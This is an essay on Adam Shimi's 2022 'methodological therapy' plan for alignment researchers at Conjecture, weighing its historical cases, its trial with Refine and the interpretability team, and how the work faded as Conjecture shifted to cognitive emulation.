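Theorists had supported these hypotheses by connecting problems, the method Shimi recommended. They had shown that a fast way to decide which edges of a sparse network lie in a triangle would also give fast methods for 3SUM and for shortest paths. Both of those looked hard, which gave two reasons to think the triangle problem was hard too, and, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams put it, "the evidence seemed good". The new algorithm solves a lopsided version of the triangle problem, and the old connections turn it into faster methods for the other two. A connection of this kind shows that a fast algorithm for one problem would give a fast algorithm for another, but not whether the first one exists.

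Later in October OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard form of satisfiability must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Gasarch. By Gasarch's count, three of the four hardness assumptions he had favoured were now false, and the fourth, the unique games conjecture, had turned out to be true. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each proved another long-held belief in November, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded as a "warmup" for it since the late 1970s.

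P versus NP is still open, and none of the new algorithms comes close to showing that P = NP. The evidence for P ≠ NP was also better from the start. Gasarch had drafted most of his post about two years earlier, and he already regretted then that nothing like the Cook–Levin theorem supported the other three hypotheses. Shimi had therefore picked the strongest example of its kind. A therapist who used P versus NP to reassure a theorist that she could work without a proof would also need to tell her about 3SUM.

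### Linsefors's objection

In the comments on Shimi's post, Linda Linsefors, a former physicist, made the most direct criticism of the four cases. She pointed out that each case uses at least one of the four activities, so the cases could equally be evidence that the activities are important. She added that several of the cases benefited from division of labour. In physics, some people run experiments while others formalize, unify or prove, so the field may still need experiments even if a particular physicist runs none.

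She was right about all four. Einstein formalized and unified, Faraday and the metrologists experimented, and the complexity theorists proved theorems. Division of labour explains the two physics cases especially well, since Einstein used other people's measurements and Maxwell supplied the mathematics that Faraday lacked. It also suggests an alternative to therapy, because a researcher who is bad at formalizing may need a collaborator with that skill more than a new view of method.

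Shimi replied that they didn't really disagree and that he might have been unclear. He accepted that the activities are often valuable, but worried that each can become a rule that one must *always* follow to be doing science. He thought the cases showed that researchers can sometimes skip an activity, because there is a shortcut or because the problem is at a different stage. Linsefors then agreed. She had been unsure whether he meant that researchers don't need all of the activities or that they don't need any of them. She thought the first claim was obvious. She wrote that the second was probably true in rare cases, but that his examples didn't support it.

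The discussion ended in agreement on the weaker claim, that a scientist can sometimes skip a step. Hardly anyone would deny this, but therapy is useful only if researchers behave as though they can't, and the plan lacks evidence that they do. Linsefors also saw the issue, noting that if the weaker claim did *not* go without saying, a lot of science would consist of going through the motions. The historical cases can't settle how alignment researchers behave. The interviews might have, but Shimi reported only that the four activities were demanding, and every interviewee could have chosen them for good reasons.

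### When proofs became cheap

Shimi's inference also depended on how much effort an activity takes. Looking for an alternative makes sense while the activity takes a lot of effort and nobody can greatly reduce it. It is now possible to greatly reduce the effort that proofs take.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant of £1 million for a project with some of the same aims. In *FLT* (2026), on the Xena blog, he wrote that the result taught mathematicians essentially nothing about the theorem, since he had already been 99.9 per cent sure of the proof. He was impressed by how much of the literature a machine could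 now check. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how a team of 1,000 AI agents reproduced the proof two months later in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them, although they started with 47 lemmas from the first attempt.

For proving theorems, then, speeding up the work was not a mistake. A researcher who insists on a proof in 2026 may lose days where a theorist in 2022 lost months, so a therapist would save her much less time by talking her out of it. But of the four activities, the interviewees mentioned proving theorems least often.

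The Fermat result is less relevant to formalizing intuitions. Anthropic's agents translated a published proof of a precise statement into a language that a computer can check, but alignment researchers who struggled to formalize an intuition usually had no precise statement. They had to define "agent" or "goal" before they could prove anything. Those definitions matter more now that machines can produce proofs quickly, because a machine can prove a statement that doesn't capture what the researcher meant. The first question in the team's therapy, about what the researcher is trying to find out, would still be worth asking.

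## What was tried, what was published and how the work stopped

Shimi ended the September post by announcing a trial run in which the team would put that question to two groups it already worked with, Conjecture's interpretability team and the participants in Refine. After that, the team expected to move on to more researchers, to newcomers and to field-builders (the people who recruit and train newcomers).

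Neither Shimi nor Conjecture seems to have published a report of the trial, so outsiders can't tell how many of these conversations took place, if any. In his later forum comments (collected under *All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*), Shimi discusses forecasts of AI progress and other people's alignment proposals, but not any results of the therapy. At one point Wentworth, whom the team had interviewed, asked Shimi what he had done right and wrong in the methodology of his older work on goals, which is the sort of question a methodological therapist would ask.

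Another exchange in those comments supports Shimi's view that a therapist has to talk to the researcher. In July 2022 he had sorted alignment researchers into those who assemble their work like a mosaic, from pieces planned in advance, and those who keep rewriting it like a palimpsest. One of these researchers told Shimi he had mislabelled them, and he agreed. He had relied on the researcher's published agenda, which looked more explicit and precise than other people's, and had given too little weight to how often the researcher revised it.

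### Refine's last weeks

Refine was well under way when the therapy post came out on 22 September. Participants had begun with a week of readings, discussions and exercises on epistemology, and the forum's *Refine* page shows that they were on their second day of blog posts by 20 August. On 24 November Shimi wrote that the cohort had finished a few weeks earlier. Participants could therefore have had therapy under that name for perhaps five or six weeks, though some of the earlier discussions may have been much like it.

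Refine had a different aim. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi describes its goal as creating conceptual alignment researchers with their own "radically different agendas", comparable to Wentworth or Kosoy. By his count, none of the five participants met it. By the end, two were pursuing their own research ideas, though not radically different ones, and a third was still developing an agenda. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the last wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

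He also listed benefits. The participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum and became more productive, some at writing and others at working through ideas. In a leaving survey, all of them said that they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Therapy might have caused the gains in productivity, but Shimi doesn't mention therapy in the postmortem. He writes that the sessions were mostly feedback on ideas and discussion of two of his own frameworks. These were epistemological vigilance and "unbounded atomic optimization", his name for the prediction about future AI behind his doubts about the six assumptions.

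A later commenter thought the score was harsh, since even a well-run programme would rarely produce a genuinely new direction. If each of the five participants had a one-in-ten chance of finding one, all five would fail about 59 per cent of the time. The score of zero is therefore weak evidence about Refine and even weaker evidence about therapy.

Shimi attributed the failure partly to having advertised mainly to effective altruists and rationalists, which made the applicants rather alike. Most of the people he chose scored well on the traits that independent research requires, such as tolerance for its emotional and material difficulties, but each needed to improve in at least one. He also wished he had started with explicit exercises, a tour of the field and a lot of criticism of the participants' models of alignment. The newcomers mostly needed to know more about the problem. None of these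 explanations involves cached methodologies, perhaps because newcomers had had less time to acquire research habits. This gives some support to the team's decision to put established researchers first.

### Faster cycles in the interpretability team

The other half of the trial involved the interpretability team, which did change how it worked that autumn. In its retrospective of 23 November, Conjecture reported that it was moving from long, deep projects to much faster "OODA loops", short cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It thought all its teams had become more productive, and that the interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six.

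Those two months began almost exactly when Shimi announced the trial, but Conjecture credited the shorter cycles and didn't mention therapy. No other public source connects the two. A therapist could have suggested shorter cycles, but so could any manager with short timelines. Conjecture also made the change company-wide and all at once, whereas therapy was supposed to start from one researcher's aims and habits.

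The comparison is loose because Conjecture didn't explain how it judged what the team had learned, and because in the first six months it had also been hiring and building its infrastructure. The interpretability team published its long study of "polytopes", regions of a network's internal space that the team proposed as basic units, on 23 September, the day after the therapy post. A team that has just finished one big project and started several small ones will probably feel that it is learning faster.

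Some of the short projects turned out well. In December the team published an interim report on sparse autoencoders, small networks meant to separate the overlapping features inside a larger one. A very simple version recovered the features the team had put into artificial data. Other laboratories later used the technique widely. But the same researchers might have produced these results without outside help with method.

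Alex Flint, commenting on Conjecture's retrospective, doubted that short cycles suited alignment research. He wrote that it had been "a long slow slog" and that the people who had made real progress had done so by staring at the problem for long periods. He asked how the company decided what to work on in each two-week sprint. That question is also relevant to methodological therapy, because a fast cycle is itself a methodology that a team can come to follow by default.

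### A trial without a measure of success

Shimi hadn't said in advance what result would count as success. He had argued that an established researcher's past work would help the team judge, but didn't say what to compare or how large a difference to look for. Even a simple measure would have been useful. For example, the team could have asked each researcher to write a plan for the next two months before the first conversation, then checked afterwards what had changed and whether the researcher was glad of the change.

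A stricter test of one research skill could give every researcher the same open-ended problems and score them on how much they found out with a fixed amount of computing power. The researchers would design the experiments and draw the conclusions, but one programmer would run the experiments for all of them, so that programming skill had little effect on the score.

With a test like this, the epistemology team could have compared researchers with and without therapy on the activity its interviewees complained about most. Setting it up would have been a lot of work for three people, and it wouldn't have covered everything the team cared about. For example, a theorist who learns to ask better questions may do no better on a task where the question is already set. The field was also so small that the team might not have found enough people to detect a small benefit from a few conversations.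 But the results could have counted clearly against therapy, which no outcome of the actual trial would have done.

### Three promised posts

In September Shimi had promised posts on Faraday and Maxwell, on the history of thermometry and on how complexity theorists produce evidence, all "soon to come". None of them appears in Conjecture's *Latest Articles*, a dated list on the company's website that runs to February 2024. The later pieces closest to the team's interests are:

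- *The First Filter* (26 November 2022), on the need to care about solving alignment and feel responsible for it
- *Biases are engines of cognition* (30 November 2022), on why cognitive biases are useful
- *Tradeoffs in complexity, abstraction, and generality* (12 December 2022), on what each of these costs a thinker
- *Human decision processes are not well factored* (17 February 2023), on how people's values interfere with their judgement of evidence

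Conjecture doesn't name the authors there, so people outside the epistemology team may have written some of these. Judging by their titles and opening paragraphs, they are short general essays, and none presents a researcher who went through methodological therapy. Shimi posted *Levels of Pluralism* on the forum in the summer of 2022, but the list dates it to July 2023, which would make the team's work seem to have lasted much longer.

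Shimi came closest to writing the thermometry post on 8 September 2024, when he recommended Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, a history of how scientists learned to measure temperature, in *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation*. Chang covers Regnault's thermometers at length, so the book contains a better case for therapy than the one Shimi had used. Shimi didn't retell it because he wanted people to read the whole book, which he thought would give them the right feel for how science works. When a reader wished for a proper distillation, Shimi answered that someone could write a really good one, but he hadn't had the intention or energy.

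The missing posts matter because the team's plan depended on historical alternatives. A therapist who has only one sentence about Faraday can tell a researcher that working without equations is possible, but not when it is a good idea. The team may have had longer notes that it used privately.

### The company's verdict

Leahy, Black, Alfour and their colleague Chris Scammell signed Conjecture's November retrospective, but Shimi did not. They gave the epistemology team "full credit" for taking on questions that few others were working on, and they thought its work had clarified much of the company's strategy. However, they concluded that it had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it".

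They judged everyone else's work about as harshly. They called the current practical use of the polytope research "negligible" and wrote that the work on language models as simulators had gone much more slowly than expected. By their standard, most of what the company had done was not meaningful progress on alignment. They therefore didn't single out epistemology as the failure, and since therapy was only two months old, their verdict can hardly be a judgement on the trial.

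Money probably affected the team more. Conjecture still believed that the field needed many different bets, but with limited funding it decided to concentrate on one unifying agenda. It described alignment funding as heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events". Those events almost certainly included the collapse earlier that month of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, an investor in Conjecture. The company also regretted spending a few months making its research easier for funders to understand. The therapy post, in which Shimi tried to explain to outsiders why the team was useful, may have been partly a product of that effort.

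At this point Conjecture still planned to work on epistemology, and was drafting an agenda that combined it with mechanistic interpretability, studying language models and building research tools. The next day, Shimi explained that he was giving up Refine partly because his team's work was "far more fundamental and neglected" than field-building. He said the team's job was to work out how to tackle alignment and that he had "an angle and a plan", which suggests he didn't expect to stop.

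### Cognitive emulation takes over

On 25 February 2023 Conjecture announced cognitive emulation as its new primary direction. The company aimed to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", which it considered a simpler and useful step towards a full solution. These systems would reason in human-like ways, so that people could understand and predict their limits.

Epistemology has no separate role in the agenda's opening statement, although the new direction resembles some of the team's earlier thinking. One of Shimi's three honest responses to unbounded optimisation had been to impose a bound on the AI, which is more or less what cognitive emulation was for. Building a machine that reasons like a person also requires some account of how people reason, which the essays on biases and decision processes might have supplied. The team would then be studying human thought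 to build an AI system, rather than as therapy for alignment researchers.

In June 2023 two anonymous writers published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a long criticism of Conjecture. They dated the company's initial agenda, which they said included epistemology, from March to November 2022, and its new agenda from then on. The dates are somewhat more credible because the writers had shown Conjecture a draft. They also named three posts that they believed the company's leaders had been most excited by in the third quarter of 2022. The posts were on simulators, polytopes and the company's policy for keeping dangerous information secret, and the epistemology team wrote none of them.

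Neither Conjecture nor the team seems to have announced the end of methodological therapy. The company most likely dropped the work between November 2022, when it decided to narrow its research, and February 2023, when it named a new priority. Individual conversations could have continued for longer without any public record.

### When did Shimi leave?

Several researchers left Conjecture around the time the agenda ended, after the company turned to cognitive emulation. They included Lee Sharkey, the lead author of the report on sparse autoencoders. It is unclear whether Shimi left then too. No dated statement of his departure has come to light, and the evidence that he left in 2023 is weak. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* describes him as "now pursuing different projects", but in a passage about Refine, and he could have been pursuing them at Conjecture. The two critics don't mention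 him when they discuss people who had left.

There are also signs that Shimi stayed close to the company for much longer. In October 2024 Leahy, Alfour and Andrea Miotti published *The Compendium*, a long argument that AI could cause human extinction. Shimi helped to write it and answered readers' comments, promising corrections in the next version. In June 2025 his forum profile still had the line "Currently at Conjecture", though he may have forgotten to remove it when he added the name of his current blog.

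By May 2026 ControlAI's *About Us* page listed Shimi as a policy researcher. It gave no starting date, so he could have changed employers at almost any time between the spring of 2023 and the spring of 2026. If his profile was accurate, he did so at least two years after therapy had disappeared from public view. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its founder, Miotti, had commented on a draft of the therapy post in 2022. According to Wikipedia's article *Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director.

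### What the three did with the idea

Little is public about Clothiaux's work after 2022. Teixeira, who had been a research engineer as well as an epistemologist at Conjecture, went on to help run PIBBSS, an organisation that brings people from other sciences into AI safety. He and Dusan Nesic took over its leadership when its director left, as Nora Ammann announced in *New Executive Team & Board*.

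In his forum comments, Teixeira argued against the idea that researchers who can't yet study superintelligence must first do a long period of philosophy. He wanted them to get quick feedback from present-day AI systems, while remembering that these are only stand-ins for the systems they worry about. Adam Scholl objected that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon would hardly have described their work as depending on immediate feedback from existing systems. Teixeira replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the industrial advances of their day. Both men used history to argue about how alignment researchers should work, as the team had in 2022, and a few famous examples again failed to settle the question.

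Some of Refine's ideas also reached MATS, a larger training programme for alignment researchers. Shimi gave its organisers his questions about epistemology and a short reading list on the history of science. He wanted their students to understand that most scientific progress had been messy and that mistakes could be productive. This was more teaching than therapy, but it could reach many more people than three therapists could.

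Shimi kept working on the theory. He called his blog "For Methods", in answer to Paul Feyerabend's *Against Method* (1975), which argued that the only principle scientists can defend in all circumstances is "anything goes". Shimi agrees with Feyerabend that no single method explains all of science, but he still thinks people can make sense of the variety of methods. He now writes about methods in general, including those of cooks, animators and historical linguists.

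His main idea there, that a method works by exploiting a regularity in the world, draws heavily on the philosopher Mark Wilson's *Physics Avoidance* (2017). Wilson asks how people, with their small brains, can solve even basic problems in physics when calculating the answer directly would usually be far beyond them. He answers that they find shortcuts, which work only where nature allows them. In *A Methodologist's Apology*, Shimi gives cooking as an example. Most dishes tolerate imprecise amounts, so a cook can do without a scale, but a baker who does so will often fail. The idea was already present at Conjecture in November 2022, when its essay on biases described each bias as exploiting "regularities of the universe".

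The 2022 plan gave no reason to expect a particular method to suit a particular problem, and this idea supplies one. *A Methodologist's Apology* explains why that matters with a story from the programmer Jimmy Koppel. In the eighteenth century the Royal Navy learned to prevent scurvy with lemon juice, but nobody knew that vitamin C was responsible. The navy later switched to limes, which were much less effective, and polar explorers were still getting scurvy in the early twentieth century. Koppel calls such advice "citrus advice", because it works until someone changes a detail that matters. Telling an alignment researcher that Faraday managed without equations is also citrus advice. With a theory of regularities, a therapist could say which features of electricity and magnetism let Faraday succeed, and check whether the researcher's problem has them.

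Shimi says he is still far from a theory that could explain why any given method works, and that he isn't studying methods full-time.
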